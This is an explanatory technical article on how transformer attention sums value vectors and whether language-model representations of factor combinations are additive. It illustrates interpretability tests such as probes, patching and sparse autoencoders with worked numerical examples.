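# How transformer attention mixes token information, and whether the result is an additive representation

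## How a transformer layer combines tokens

A transformer is a neural network that takes in a sequence of items, such as the words of a text, and keeps one vector (a list of numbers) for each. Each layer in a stack changes these vectors a little. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design for machine translation, and almost all large language models now use it.

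Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between positions in the text by giving the vector at one position a weighted sum of vectors from other positions. A multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network with one hidden layer, then transforms the vector at each position separately. Some tasks depend on a combination, such as a first name and surname, or a colour and the object that has it. Attention has to bring the parts to one position, and it does so by adding vectors.

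### Tokens, embeddings and the residual stream

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, give the example of "Libertarian", which reaches GPT-2, a language model from 2019, as "Liber" followed by "tarian". The model stores one learned vector, an embedding, for every token in the vocabulary. GPT-2 also stores one for every position in the text, and its input at position i is the sum of the two:

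xᵢ = embedding of the token at i + embedding of position i

Many later models leave out the position vector and bring position in when they compute attention.

Every attention and MLP layer adds its output to the vector at each position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the residual stream. At any depth it equals the original embedding plus the outputs of all the layers so far. A layer can remove something only by adding its negative, and Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some parts of trained models do this. From the second layer on, the vector at "tarian" usually also contains information from earlier tokens, although people still call it that token's vector. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the model converts these scores into probabilities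 for the next token.

The original transformer had 512 numbers in each residual vector. Reflection's open-weight model Beam has 5,120, along with 52 layers and a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026).

### Attention, step by step

An attention layer has several heads that run in parallel, each with its own learned matrices W_Q, W_K, W_V and W_O. Each head computes its output at position i as follows.

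1. It forms a query from the current position, qᵢ = W_Q xᵢ, and a key from every source position j, kⱼ = W_K xⱼ.
2. It scores each source by the dot product of query and key, sᵢⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d, where d is the length of the query. Dot products of long vectors tend to be large, and Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large scores would leave the next step with almost no gradient to learn from, hence the division. A model that predicts the next token sets the score of every later position to minus infinity, so that nothing flows backwards from the future.
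3. The softmax function turns scores into attention weights, aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₘ exp(sᵢₘ). The weights are never negative and sum to one over the source positions.
4. Each source position supplies a value vector, vⱼ = W_O W_V xⱼ. (Many papers use this name for the shorter vector W_V xⱼ. Since W_O is linear, it makes no difference whether the model applies it before or after the sum.)
5. The head's output is the weighted sum Σⱼ aᵢⱼ vⱼ.

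The layer then sums over its heads h and adds the result to the residual stream:

rᵢ = xᵢ + Σₕ Σⱼ aᵢⱼʰ vⱼʰ

Vaswani and colleagues wrote the sum over heads in another form, joining the short head outputs end to end and multiplying the resulting long vector by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues point out that cutting this matrix into one block per head gives exactly the sum above, so the heads of a layer act independently and their outputs add.

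W_V and W_O also limit what a head can pass from one token to another. Each of Beam's 48 heads works with 128-dimensional vectors, so everything one head adds to the 5,120-dimensional stream lies in a subspace of at most 128 dimensions.

### Where a head reads and what it copies

Elhage and colleagues treat a head as two separate mechanisms because W_Q and W_K affect only the attention weights, while W_V and W_O affect only the value vectors. The query-key circuit, W_Qᵀ W_K, takes the vectors at two positions and returns a number, the score. The output-value circuit, W_O W_V, takes the vector at one source position and returns the vector the head copies from there.

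Kamoda and colleagues read query-key circuits directly from the weights of GPT-2. In one head of the first layer, when the current token is "tarian", the earlier token with the largest token-to-token term in its score is "Liber". This shows where the head tends to attend from "tarian", but not what information it moves there, which depends on the other two matrices.

Because of this separation, a value vector does not depend on the position that receives it. If two later positions attend to "Liber" with the same weight in some head, both receive the same vector from it, whatever tokens are at those positions.

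### The MLP

The MLP takes the vector r at one position and computes

MLP(r) = W_out g(W_in r + b_in) + b_out

where g is a nonlinear function that acts on each number separately. Vaswani and colleagues used the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones by zero. Current models mostly use smoother or gated relatives of it.

Each number that comes out of g is the activation of one neuron. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) rewrites the formula neuron by neuron. Each neuron takes the dot product of r with its input vector, applies g to get its activation, and adds its output vector, multiplied by that activation, to the residual stream. The MLP's output is therefore a weighted sum too, but its vectors are fixed parameters of the model and only the weights depend on the text.

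*The Transformer Cookbook* (Yang, Watson and colleagues, 2025) collects hand-built feed-forward layers that exactly compute the larger of two numbers or any true-or-false function of a list of bits. Its construction for multiplying two numbers is only approximate.

In a standard transformer, the MLPs hold about two thirds of the parameters. Many recent models replace the single MLP in a layer with a set of MLPs called experts. In 49 of its 52 layers, Beam has 256 experts, and a small routing function selects eight for each token. Like an ordinary MLP, each expert processes one position at a time, so a neuron can respond to "Liber" and "tarian" together only after attention has put information from both into the same vector.

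### Layer normalisation

Attention and MLP layers in modern models do not receive the residual stream as it stands. They receive a rescaled copy. Layer normalisation computes

LN(x) = γ ⊙ (x − μ) / σ + β

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the numbers in x, γ and β are learned vectors, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. A common variant, RMSNorm, skips the subtraction of the mean and divides by the root mean square. Beam uses it throughout.

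Subtracting the mean and multiplying by γ are linear operations, but dividing by σ is not. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) proves that the division does not change directions, so a feature that always lies along one direction before normalisation lies along one fixed direction afterwards. The exception is the direction in which all entries are equal, which subtracting the mean removes. The division does change the feature's size, because σ depends on everything else in the vector.

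This has a measurable effect. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, estimated how much each attention head in GPT-2 Small contributes directly to the score of the correct next token. The exact method subtracts the head's output from the final residual stream, normalises again and compares the scores. A popular shortcut, which keeps the old σ, was off by 49% of the average size of the true effect. The researchers then replaced σ with a constant, one normalisation step at a time, while training GPT-2 models a little further. The loss on filtered test text ended only 0.03 to 0.10 above that of the best comparison model, and the shortcut became exact. GPT-2 can evidently work without the division, but ignoring it when analysing the ordinary model introduces errors.

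### Which steps are linear

| Step | Linear in the residual stream vectors? |
|---|---|
| Normalisation | No, because of the division by σ |
| Attention scores | No: each score multiplies two vectors together |
| Softmax | No |
| Value vectors | Yes, after normalisation |
| Weighted sum over source tokens | Only if the attention weights stay fixed |
| Sum over heads, addition to the residual stream | Yes |
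| MLP | No, because of g |

Elhage and colleagues describe a thought experiment in which one runs a model twice and forces the attention weights from the first run on the second. If the transformer has only attention layers, and normalisation is set aside, the final scores in the second run are a linear function of the input tokens, so one can trace every contribution to its source. This no longer holds when the model has MLP layers, because their function g remains nonlinear even when the attention weights are frozen.

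### Changes in recent models

The formulas above describe the standard layer. Several recent models alter it in ways that bear on the sums.

Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, compared gates at several points in the attention layer. A gate between W_V and W_O worked best. It multiplies each entry of the weighted sum by a number between 0 and 1 that the model computes from the current position. In a model with 15 billion parameters, this lowered perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 6.026 to 5.761. Qiu and colleagues attribute the gain partly to the added nonlinearity, because without a gate W_V and W_O are two consecutive linear maps, which are equivalent to one. Beam has such a gate, and the technical report *Motif 3* (2026) describes a similar one. With a gate, the destination token affects each entry of a source token's contribution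 separately, in addition to scaling the whole contribution by the attention weight.

The gate also reduces a side effect of softmax. Because a head's weights must sum to one even when there is nothing useful to copy, trained models often put the weight on the first token. In the ungated model of Qiu and colleagues, the first token received 46.7% of all attention on average, compared with 4.8% with the gate. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the report on a model family from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes adding a learned constant to the softmax denominator instead, which lets a head's weights sum to less than one, even to nearly zero. These models also merge the keys and values of neighbouring tokens before attention, so a single "source" may already be a weighted sum of several tokens.

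The residual stream has changed as well. Beam rescales the stream after every addition to keep it from growing with depth, so it stays proportional to the plain sum. DeepSeek-V4 keeps several residual streams in parallel and uses matrices to mix them from layer to layer. *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) notes that most interpretability techniques assume a single stream. These techniques do not carry over directly to DeepSeek-V4's design.

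### A worked example with two tokens

This example uses the tokens "Liber" and "tarian", with invented two-dimensional vectors x₁ = (1, 0) and x₂ = (0, 1). The model has one head and, for now, no normalisation. The current position is the second token.

Let W_Q turn x₂ into the query q₂ = (1.55, 0), and let W_K leave vectors unchanged, so the keys are (1, 0) and (0, 1). The scores are 1.55 / √2 ≈ 1.10 for "Liber" and 0 for "tarian". Their exponentials are about 3 and 1, which gives attention weights of 0.75 and 0.25.

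Let W_O W_V multiply every vector by 4. The value vectors are then (4, 0) and (0, 4), and the head's output is

0.75 × (4, 0) + 0.25 × (0, 4) = (3, 1)

Adding this to x₂ gives the residual stream vector (0, 1) + (3, 1) = (3, 2).

The MLP has two ReLU neurons and no output bias. Neuron A adds the two coordinates and subtracts 4, and its output vector is (1, −1). Neuron B subtracts the first coordinate from the second, and its output vector is (0, 1).

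- Neuron A: max(0, 3 + 2 − 4) = 1
- Neuron B: max(0, 2 − 3) = 0

The MLP's output is 1 × (1, −1) + 0 × (0, 1) = (1, −1), and the layer's output is (3, 2) + (1, −1) = (4, 1).

The vector (3, 2) can be split by origin. "Liber" contributed (3, 0), and "tarian" contributed (0, 2), half through the head and half through its own embedding. Given (3, 0) alone, the MLP returns (0, 0). Given (0, 2) alone, it returns (0, 2). These outputs add up to (0, 2), but the MLP returns (1, −1) when given both contributions together. The outputs differ because neuron A is active here only when both contributions are present, and the contribution from "Liber" switches neuron B off. The constant 4 in neuron A does not explain the difference by itself, because the MLP returns zero for a zero vector.

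The other two nonlinear steps are the computation of attention weights and RMSNorm, and the same example illustrates both. Suppose the embedding of "Liber" doubles to (2, 0). With frozen attention weights, its contribution doubles to (6, 0) and nothing else changes. If the head recomputes its weights, they become 0.90 and 0.10, and "Liber" contributes about (7.2, 0). The contribution of "tarian" through the head falls from (0, 1) to (0, 0.4), although its embedding hasn't changed. RMSNorm has a similar effect even with frozen weights. It turns (3, 2) into (1.18, 0.78) and (6, 2) into (1.34, 0.45), so the second coordinate of the output shrinks when the first coordinate of the input grows.

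The vector (3, 2) is nevertheless a sum with one term from each token. It closely resembles an additive representation, in which the vector for a combination equals a common mean plus one vector for each factor's value. A factor is a variable such as the first name or the surname. But the attention formula describes only the operations that produced a vector. Whether transformers represent combinations additively also depends on the geometry that the vectors of all the different combinations form, and on what later layers compute from those vectors.

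## What an additive representation is and how it is tested

Additivity is a property of a set of vectors, one for each combination of two factors, and depends on how the vectors lie relative to one another. It doesn't apply to a single vector such as (3, 2), because there are infinitely many ways to split any vector into two parts.

### The additive decomposition

Take two factors, such as first name and surname, and call their values a and b. For each combination, vector(a, b) is the model's internal vector at a chosen layer and position, usually the average over many texts that contain the combination. It is always possible to write it as

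vector(a, b) = m + u(a) + v(b) + interaction(a, b)

where m is the mean over all combinations, u(a) is the mean over the combinations that contain a, minus m, and v(b) is the corresponding difference for b. The interaction term is whatever remains. The representation is additive if this term is zero for every combination.

Statisticians know the formula from the analysis of variance. *Factorized Representations of Concurrent Temporal Variables in Pretrained Language Models* (Zhang and Marin-Llobet, 2026) applies it to two "timers": the number of sentences since a text last changed language, and the number since it last changed topic. *Everyone Was Right* (Houghton, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) applies it to words and grammatical classes, such as "walk" as a noun and as a verb. In *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (Yan, Yang and Zhong, 2026), the factors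 are the task behind a sequence and the current token, and the interaction only has to approach zero as the context grows.

If the interaction is zero, replacing a with a′ moves the vector by u(a′) − u(a), whatever b is. Two values of each factor then give four vectors at the corners of a parallelogram, and any three corners determine the fourth. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, tested this on small recurrent networks that copy or reverse sequences of numbers. For example, the vector for 2 1 7, minus the one for 3 1 0, plus the one for 3 5 0, should equal the vector for 2 5 7. In 99.2% of such cases, the vector closest to the calculated one belonged to the correct sequence.

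Additivity is a strong restriction. One artificial language in the experiments of Houghton and colleagues has 60 word forms and 4 classes, which makes 240 combinations. An unrestricted representation has 240 free vectors, while an additive one has only 63: the mean, 59 for the forms and 3 for the classes. (The u vectors and the v vectors each average to zero, so the last form vector and the last class vector follow from the others.) The interaction accounts for the other 177.

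The usual measure of departure from additivity is the interaction share. It is the sum of the squared lengths of the interaction terms, divided by the sum of the squared distances of all the vectors from m.

### A worked example in one dimension

Suppose each factor has two values and each "vector" is a single number.

| | b₁ | b₂ |
|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 0 | 2 |
| a₂ | 3 | 5 |

These numbers are additive. Going from b₁ to b₂ adds 2 in both rows, and going from a₁ to a₂ adds 3 in both columns. The mean is 2.5, the u values are −1.5 and 1.5, and the v values are −1 and 1.

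Now change the 5 to 9. The mean becomes 3.5, the u values −2.5 and 2.5, and the v values −2 and 2.

| Combination | Value | m + u + v | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₁, b₁ | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| a₁, b₂ | 2 | 3 | −1 |
| a₂, b₁ | 3 | 4 | −1 |
| a₂, b₂ | 9 | 8 | 1 |

The squared interactions sum to 4, and the squared distances from the mean sum to 12.25 + 2.25 + 0.25 + 30.25 = 45, so the interaction share is 4/45, or 8.9%. Even with a share this small, predicting the last value additively from the other three gives 2 + 3 − 0 = 5, when the true value is 9. The share is small because the decomposition fits m, u and v to all four values, including the last one, which spreads the discrepancy of 4 evenly over the four cells. Squared, four errors of 1 add up to only 4, compared with 16 for one error of 4.

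### Properties that resemble additivity

A second example helps distinguish additivity from related properties. It codes each of two factors, a and b, as +1 or −1 and represents their combination by the vector (a, b, ab). The four vectors are (1, 1, 1), (1, −1, −1), (−1, 1, −1) and (−1, −1, 1). Their mean is zero, u(a) is (a, 0, 0), v(b) is (0, b, 0), and the interaction is (0, 0, ab), which accounts for one third of the variance. The four points form a regular tetrahedron and are all equally far apart, so two combinations that share a value are no closer together than two that share none.

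**Linear decodability.** The sign of the first coordinate gives a and the sign of the second gives b, so a linear probe reads both factors perfectly from a representation that is not additive. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2026) makes the same point about image models. A representation can also be additive without every factor being linearly decodable. The values 0, 2, 3 and 5 are additive, but no threshold separates 0 and 3 from 2 and 5, so a linear probe cannot read b from them.

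Whether two factors lie in orthogonal subspaces does not determine whether their representation is additive. The tetrahedron has an interaction even though u and v lie along perpendicular axes, while the one-dimensional example has none even though both factors lie along the same line. A factored representation, which keeps each factor in its own subspace and stores nothing else, is always additive, and with many factors it needs far fewer dimensions than a joint one. But an additive representation need not be factored. For example, Zhang and Marin-Llobet found mostly additive timer vectors in ten pretrained models, although the planes associated with the two timers were on average 54° apart at their closest, compared with 80° for unrelated planes.

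Many interpretability methods describe an internal vector as a sum of a few feature vectors from a long list. Such a sum is additive in a and b if every feature responds to only one of them, but the description does not require this. For example, the tetrahedron fits the description if each combination of a and b has its own feature.

An additive output does not imply an additive representation, or the reverse. A later layer that adds the first two coordinates of the tetrahedron computes a + b, an additive output from a non-additive representation. Conversely, a ReLU neuron that subtracts 4 from its input turns the additive values 0, 2, 3 and 5 into 0, 0, 0 and 1, which is an "and" of the two factors. Houghton and colleagues found non-additive representations behind additive outputs in trained networks. They trained small networks on artificial languages in which the scores for the next token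 contained no interaction between form and class. In networks with ReLU neurons, the hidden layer often contained an interaction anyway. Its median share was only about 0.6% in the widest networks, but it was distinguishable from zero in 45% of runs, against 5% expected by chance. Networks without a nonlinearity cannot create an interaction from additive inputs.

### Other ways to represent a combination

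In the opposite of an additive representation, every combination has its own unrelated vector. The tetrahedron is the smallest case. If the first factor has p values, the second has q, and the vectors are equally long and mutually orthogonal, the interaction share is (p − 1)(q − 1) / (pq − 1). This is 33% for a two-by-two grid, 50% for three by three and 82% for ten by ten, so the same share means different things for grids of different sizes.

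Between these extremes lie schemes for binding, which record which item has which role. Adding the item vectors themselves is not enough. With the representation x + y, "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" come out the same. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, survey the alternatives. The simplest is additive matrix binding, which uses two different fixed matrices:

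r = Ax + By

Swapping x and y now changes the result. If A and B are random rotations and the features inside x and y are nearly orthogonal, the features of Ax and By are also nearly orthogonal, so a later layer can read either item with a dot product. Interference increases, however, because the vector now has to keep twice as many features apart. Wattenberg and Viégas compare this to attention, where each head applies its own matrix W_O W_V before adding. They note that the match is inexact because each head's matrix has low rank and nothing guarantees that different heads write in nearly orthogonal directions.

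Additive matrix binding is an additive representation, with u(x) equal to Ax and v(y) equal to By, apart from the means. It also requires both matrices to act on the same item vectors, so that "cats" as subject and "cats" as object are computed from the same vector. When the item vectors are linearly independent, this requirement can always be met, because there are matrices that map them to any chosen vectors. It becomes testable when there are more items than dimensions.

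Tensor product representations, which the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky introduced in 1990, use multiplication to bind. They describe a structure as a set of items, called fillers, each paired with a role. *Basic Reasoning with Tensor Product Representations* (2016) gives the string "acb" as an example: the filler a has the first position as its role, c the second and b the third. Each filler has a vector f and each role a vector r. The outer product f rᵀ is a table that contains every number in f multiplied by every number in r, and the whole structure is the sum of these tables:

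T = Σᵢ fᵢ rᵢᵀ

We can recover a role's filler by multiplying T by a vector whose dot product is 1 with that role's vector and 0 with all the other role vectors. Such a vector exists whenever the role vectors are linearly independent.

T is a matrix, whereas a residual stream holds a vector. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, therefore stack the columns of T into one long vector, multiply it by a matrix W and add a constant c. If the roles stay fixed, this reduces to additive matrix binding. Suppose x always has the role vector p and y always has q. The columns of x pᵀ are p₁x, p₂x and so on. Cut W into blocks W₁, W₂ and so on, one for each column. Then W turns the stacked x pᵀ into (p₁W₁ + p₂W₂ + …)x. The bracket does not depend on x, so call it A, and call the corresponding bracket for q B. The full representation is

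Ax + By + c

Conversely, any additive matrix binding can be written as a linearly transformed tensor product by giving the first role the vector (1, 0) and the second (0, 1), and setting W₁ = A and W₂ = B. *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks* (2020) makes the related observation that role vectors of this kind turn a tensor product into a row of separate slots.

A test that varies only the items therefore cannot distinguish the two schemes, because both predict an interaction of exactly zero. Some successful predictions thus fit both schemes. For example, Zhang and McCoy correctly derive the number analogies above from the tensor product formula, but the terms also cancel in Ax + By + c. A tensor product makes a distinctive prediction only when there are more roles than dimensions in the role vectors, because the matrices for different roles must then be combinations of a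 few shared blocks.

Whether a representation is additive also depends on whether role is one of the factors. For a single pair f rᵀ, with mean filler f̄ and mean role r̄, the interaction between filler and role is (f − f̄)(r − r̄)ᵀ. If both means are zero, the interaction share is 100%. A tensor product can therefore be perfectly additive when the factors are "subject word" and "object word" but entirely non-additive when they are "word" and "role", so anyone claiming additivity has to say which factors they mean.

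### Measuring the interaction share

With a limited number of texts, the mean vector for each combination is noisy, and some of that noise ends up in the interaction term, so a measured share needs comparison values. Zhang and Marin-Llobet studied three values of each timer, nine combinations in all, and found a mean interaction share of 10.1% across ten models. To estimate the share that noise alone would produce, they kept the real scatter of the vectors around their means but replaced the means with their additive fit. The share was then 5.2%. Shuffling the timer labels raised it to about 50%, the value that the formula above gives for unrelated vectors in a three-by-three grid. The models' vectors thus depart from additivity by more than noise explains, but they are much closer to additive than to having a separate vector for each combination.

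Houghton and colleagues deal with noise differently. They split the texts into halves, compute the decomposition for each half, and take the dot product of the two estimates of each component. Noise that differs between the halves cancels on average, while a reproducible interaction remains.

With either correction, a small average can still hide one badly wrong combination, as in the worked example. The share also depends on how each dimension is scaled. In many transformers, a few dimensions have far larger values than the rest and can dominate any sum of squares, so Houghton and colleagues first divide every dimension by its standard deviation. A small interaction can also contain usable information. For nouns and verbs, Houghton and colleagues found interaction shares between 10% and 25% in the last layers of six language models. In one of the six, Pythia 1.4B, they then removed each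 word's own mean and the direction that separates nouns from verbs in general. A probe on the remainder could still tell a word's noun uses from its verb uses with 94% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

### Predicting combinations left out of the fit

A more direct test leaves one combination out, estimates u and v from the others, and compares the prediction with the true vector. In the worked example, this shows the error of 4. Guo, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Compositionality of Classic and State-of-the-Art Embeddings*, apply this test to sentence vectors, among others. They average the vectors of sentences that express the same set of concepts, such as location, theatre name and genre, and predict each average from the other sets. They score the prediction by its squared error, its angle to the true vector, and whether the true vector is its nearest neighbour. As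 a baseline, they repeat the procedure with randomly reassigned concepts.

Zhang and Marin-Llobet held out documents instead of combinations. They fitted an additive model and a free model on half of the documents. The free model has nine unrelated means, so it can represent any interaction. On the other half, the additive model explained 81.0% of the variance between combinations and the free model explained 78.2%. The free model did worse because it also fitted noise. There could still be an interaction, but half the documents were too few to estimate it well enough for it to help.

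McCoy and colleagues test for shared item vectors by holding out some pairs of letter and position. They train an explicit tensor product formula to reproduce a network's vectors, but withhold, for example, every list with the letter C in third place. If the network stored each pair as an unrelated vector, the formula could only guess the order of the letters whose pairs were withheld. For n such letters, a guess would be right one time in n!, or one in six for three letters. Accuracy above this level means that a letter's vector in one position helps to predict its vector in another. Matrix binding and tensor products both predict this relationship, which ordinary additivity does not require.

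Even when researchers hold out a whole combination while fitting their formula, the network may have been trained on that combination thousands of times. A successful test therefore shows how the network's vectors are arranged, but not how the network would handle a combination absent from its training data.

### Linear probes

A successful linear probe shows that a factor can be read from the vectors with a weighted sum, for the model, layer and data tested. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, argue that the definition of the factor matters as much as any of these. Their example is a small transformer trained on moves in the board game Othello. Probes for "black" and "white" pieces reached 62–75% accuracy, while probes for "mine" and "yours" reached 99% on the same network.

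High probe accuracy can be misleading. The probe may pick up a correlated property, such as word frequency instead of part of speech, and a sufficiently flexible probe can exploit noise (*Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026). A common check, which *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes, is a control task that gives each word a random label. A probe that learns these labels too may simply be memorising words. Even without these problems, a probe only establishes what Lee and colleagues call representation formation. It doesn't show whether the model uses the information to produce its output.

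A probe provides evidence about additivity when it is tested on combinations of values left out of its training. A maximum-margin linear probe for a, trained on three corners of the tetrahedron, (1, 1, 1), (1, −1, −1) and (−1, 1, −1), uses the direction (2, −1, 1) with a threshold of −1. The fourth corner, (−1, −1, 1), scores 0, so the probe misclassifies it, although another linear probe classifies all four corners correctly. With the additive vectors (a, b), the same training procedure produces a probe that classifies the fourth combination correctly.

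Uselis and colleagues prove a general version for factors with two values each and probes trained by gradient descent on the standard logistic loss. If the probes classify all combinations correctly and give exactly the same probabilities whichever permitted subset of the combinations they are trained on, then the vectors must be additive and the directions of different factors must be orthogonal. The converse also holds. Real probes will at best come close to exact agreement.

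### Removing a subspace and retraining the probe

One can find where a factor's information lies by deleting part of the space and testing what remains readable. Zhang and Marin-Llobet took the plane containing the mean vectors for a timer's three values, projected it out of every hidden state, and trained a new probe. Retraining is necessary because the old probe could fail just because it relied on the deleted directions, even if the same information survives elsewhere. Removing the language timer's plane eliminated 84% of the above-chance accuracy for that timer, while removing the topic timer's plane eliminated 1.6% of it.

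Two planes can overlap and still be separately removable. According to *Hidden not Deleted* (2026), if two unit vectors have dot product ρ, removing the direction of one leaves the other with a squared length of 1 − ρ². At an angle of 54°, about 65% of the squared length remains. A retrained probe can scale up what is left, so the loss only matters if the remaining signal is weak compared with the noise.

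Being able to remove one feature without affecting another does not show that a representation is additive. In the tetrahedron, deleting the first coordinate stops a linear probe from reading a and leaves b intact, as it would in an additive representation. But the deletion leaves information about a, because the remaining coordinates are b and ab, and their product is a. *LEACE* (2023) gives a formula for removing all linearly readable information about a label while changing the vectors as little as possible. As *MANCE* (2026) explains, a nonlinear probe can still recover the label afterwards from differences in how each class's vectors vary. An MLP is also nonlinear, so a later layer might be able to do the same.

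### Patching and editing

Activation patching replaces an internal vector with the corresponding one from another input and records how the output changes. This tests directly whether the model uses the information in the vector, and the results can disagree with those of probes. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports on vision transformers that count objects. In the middle layers, patching the vectors at the objects' positions changed the answer, although probes recovered little about the count from them. In the last layer, probes could read the count from these vectors, but patching them no longer affected the answer.

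Patching a whole vector doesn't test additivity, because the new vector includes its own interaction term. A better test changes one factor's contribution by subtracting u(a) and adding u(a′), then checks whether the model behaves as if the input had been (a′, b), for every b. This edit moves the corner (1, 1, 1) of the tetrahedron to (−1, 1, 1), which is not the vector of any combination. McCoy and colleagues make such edits with their fitted formula. For example, they subtract the vector for "Z in third place" from the representation of the list Q, M, Z and add the one for "U in third place". In small networks trained on letter sequences, the output changed as intended almost every time. Such success supports additivity as far as it affects later layers, but the representation may still contain an interaction term that the edit gets wrong without changing the output.

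A failed test is harder to interpret. Zhang and Marin-Llobet shifted hidden states by the difference between two timer values, and a linear probe then gave the intended reading in 94% of cases. They also tested whether one such shift changed the probabilities the models gave to an English and a German continuation, and found no consistent effect beyond that of an equally long shift for the other timer. Yet in all ten models these probabilities did depend on the position in the language schedule. The models may compute the schedule position from other directions, or read it at layers and token positions other than the single one the researchers edited.

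### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns its dictionary without being told the factors, which makes it useful for finding candidate features. Good reconstruction is weak evidence for additivity, because a dictionary with one entry per combination can reconstruct a non-additive representation perfectly. An entry that responds to one value of a factor equally strongly across all values of the other is better evidence. Additive matrix binding, where vectors have the form x + Ay, is harder to detect. Wattenberg and Viégas show that an ideal dictionary for such vectors would contain every feature twice, once as itself and once multiplied by A, with nothing to indicate that the two are related. Showing that the model uses an entry again requires an intervention. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) took a probe that distinguishes true from false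 statements, decomposed it into SAE features, and removed some of those features from the model. The features most closely aligned with the probe's direction were not necessarily the ones that influenced the model's answers.

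## Why a sum of value vectors does not by itself show additive representation

In the worked example with "Liber" and "tarian", the vector (3, 2) was the sum of one contribution from each token. One could argue from this that transformers represent combinations additively.

### The argument from resemblance

1. An attention head outputs a sum with one vector for each source token.
2. An additive representation is a sum with one vector for each factor's value, plus a common mean.
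3. The MLP and all later layers learn about other positions only through such sums.
4. Therefore the model represents combinations of factors additively.

The argument works best when each factor has its own token, such as a first name followed by a surname, and a head in the first layer copies from both. Even then, the conclusion also requires that the attention weight on one token not depend on the other token, that each value vector depend on only one factor, and that later layers preserve the additive structure. A trained transformer can violate any of these conditions.

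### Attention weights depend on every token

Suppose the current position attends to just two tokens. One is a₁ or a₂ and the other is b₁ or b₂. The exponentiated score is 3 for a₂ and 1 for each of the others. To keep things simple, each value vector is a single number: 4 for a₂, 8 for b₂, and 0 for a₁ and b₁. The head then outputs:

| | b₁ | b₂ |
|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 0 | ½ × 8 = 4 |
| a₂ | ¾ × 4 = 3 | ¾ × 4 + ¼ × 8 = 5 |

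Replacing b₁ with b₂ adds 4 next to a₁ but only 2 next to a₂, because a₂ reduces the attention weight on the other token. Additivity would require the last cell to be 3 + 4 = 7 instead of 5. The interaction share is 1/14, or about 7%, even though every value vector depends on only one factor.

The interaction comes from the softmax denominator. If x is 1 for a₂ and 0 otherwise, and y is 1 for b₂ and 0 otherwise, the output is (12x + 8y) / (2 + 2x). Viswanathan, Dimitrov and colleagues (2026) prove in *Formally Verified Autoresearch for Analyzing the Expressivity of Multi-Head Attention* that in a one-layer model whose inputs are bits, a linear readout of a head is always a ratio of this form, where the numerator and denominator are each a linear function of the bits plus a constant.

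The attention weights can even carry all of the information. The following example uses two heads, A and B, to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two bits is 1. It is adapted from a construction in Rajaraman, Sundaram and Tesfaye (2026), *The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention*. The current token attends to itself and to the two bits. The bits have value vectors of zero in both heads, while the current token has the value 48 in head A and −36 in head B. In head A, the exponentiated scores are 1 for the current token, 0.5 for a bit that is 0 and 1.5 for a bit that is 1. In head B, they are 0.5, 0.25 and 1.25.

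| Number of ones | Head A | Head B | A + B − 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 × 48 = 24 | 1/2 × (−36) = −18 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/3 × 48 = 16 | 1/4 × (−36) = −9 | 1 |
| 2 | 1/4 × 48 = 12 | 1/6 × (−36) = −6 | 0 |

The result is a sum of value vectors, none of which contains any information about the bits, and its interaction share is 100%.

*Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models* (Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues, 2024) draws a more general conclusion from the softmax, that transformers cannot represent additive models. In the paper, an additive model gives every token a weight and outputs a constant plus the sum of the weights, so each further positive word raises a film review's score by a fixed amount. The proof uses inputs that repeat a single token. All copies have the same value vector and the attention weights sum to one, so the head outputs that vector however many copies there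 are. The MLP then receives the same input each time, and the same reasoning applies to every later layer. An additive model would add the token's weight again for each copy.

The proof assumes a model without position embeddings. Position embeddings make the copies differ, so an MLP could in principle count them. A fixed first token, such as the one that the language model BERT usually puts before a text, would also help, because its share of the attention falls as the text gets longer. Leemann and colleagues argue that an MLP of reasonable size could not do this for all possible texts. They also tested unmodified models by training BERT, its smaller relative DistilBERT and GPT-2 on artificial texts made from ten words, with labels drawn from an exactly additive rule. They then repeated the word "perfect" different numbers of times. Under the rule, the score should rise steadily, but the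 transformers' outputs stayed almost constant. Small fully connected networks followed the rule fairly well.

Leemann and colleagues propose a model called SLALOM as a better description of transformers. It gives each token two numbers, a value and an importance, and averages the values using softmax weights computed from the importances, as in the two-by-two example above. When they removed up to ten random tokens from a text, SLALOM predicted the change in the transformers' outputs with up to 70% less error than the closest competing method.

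These results concern a model's output on texts of different lengths. They don't show whether the internal vectors for a first name and a surname, which together always take up two tokens, are additive. If a head's attention weights barely change from one name to another, its output is nearly additive.

### Value vectors in later layers contain context

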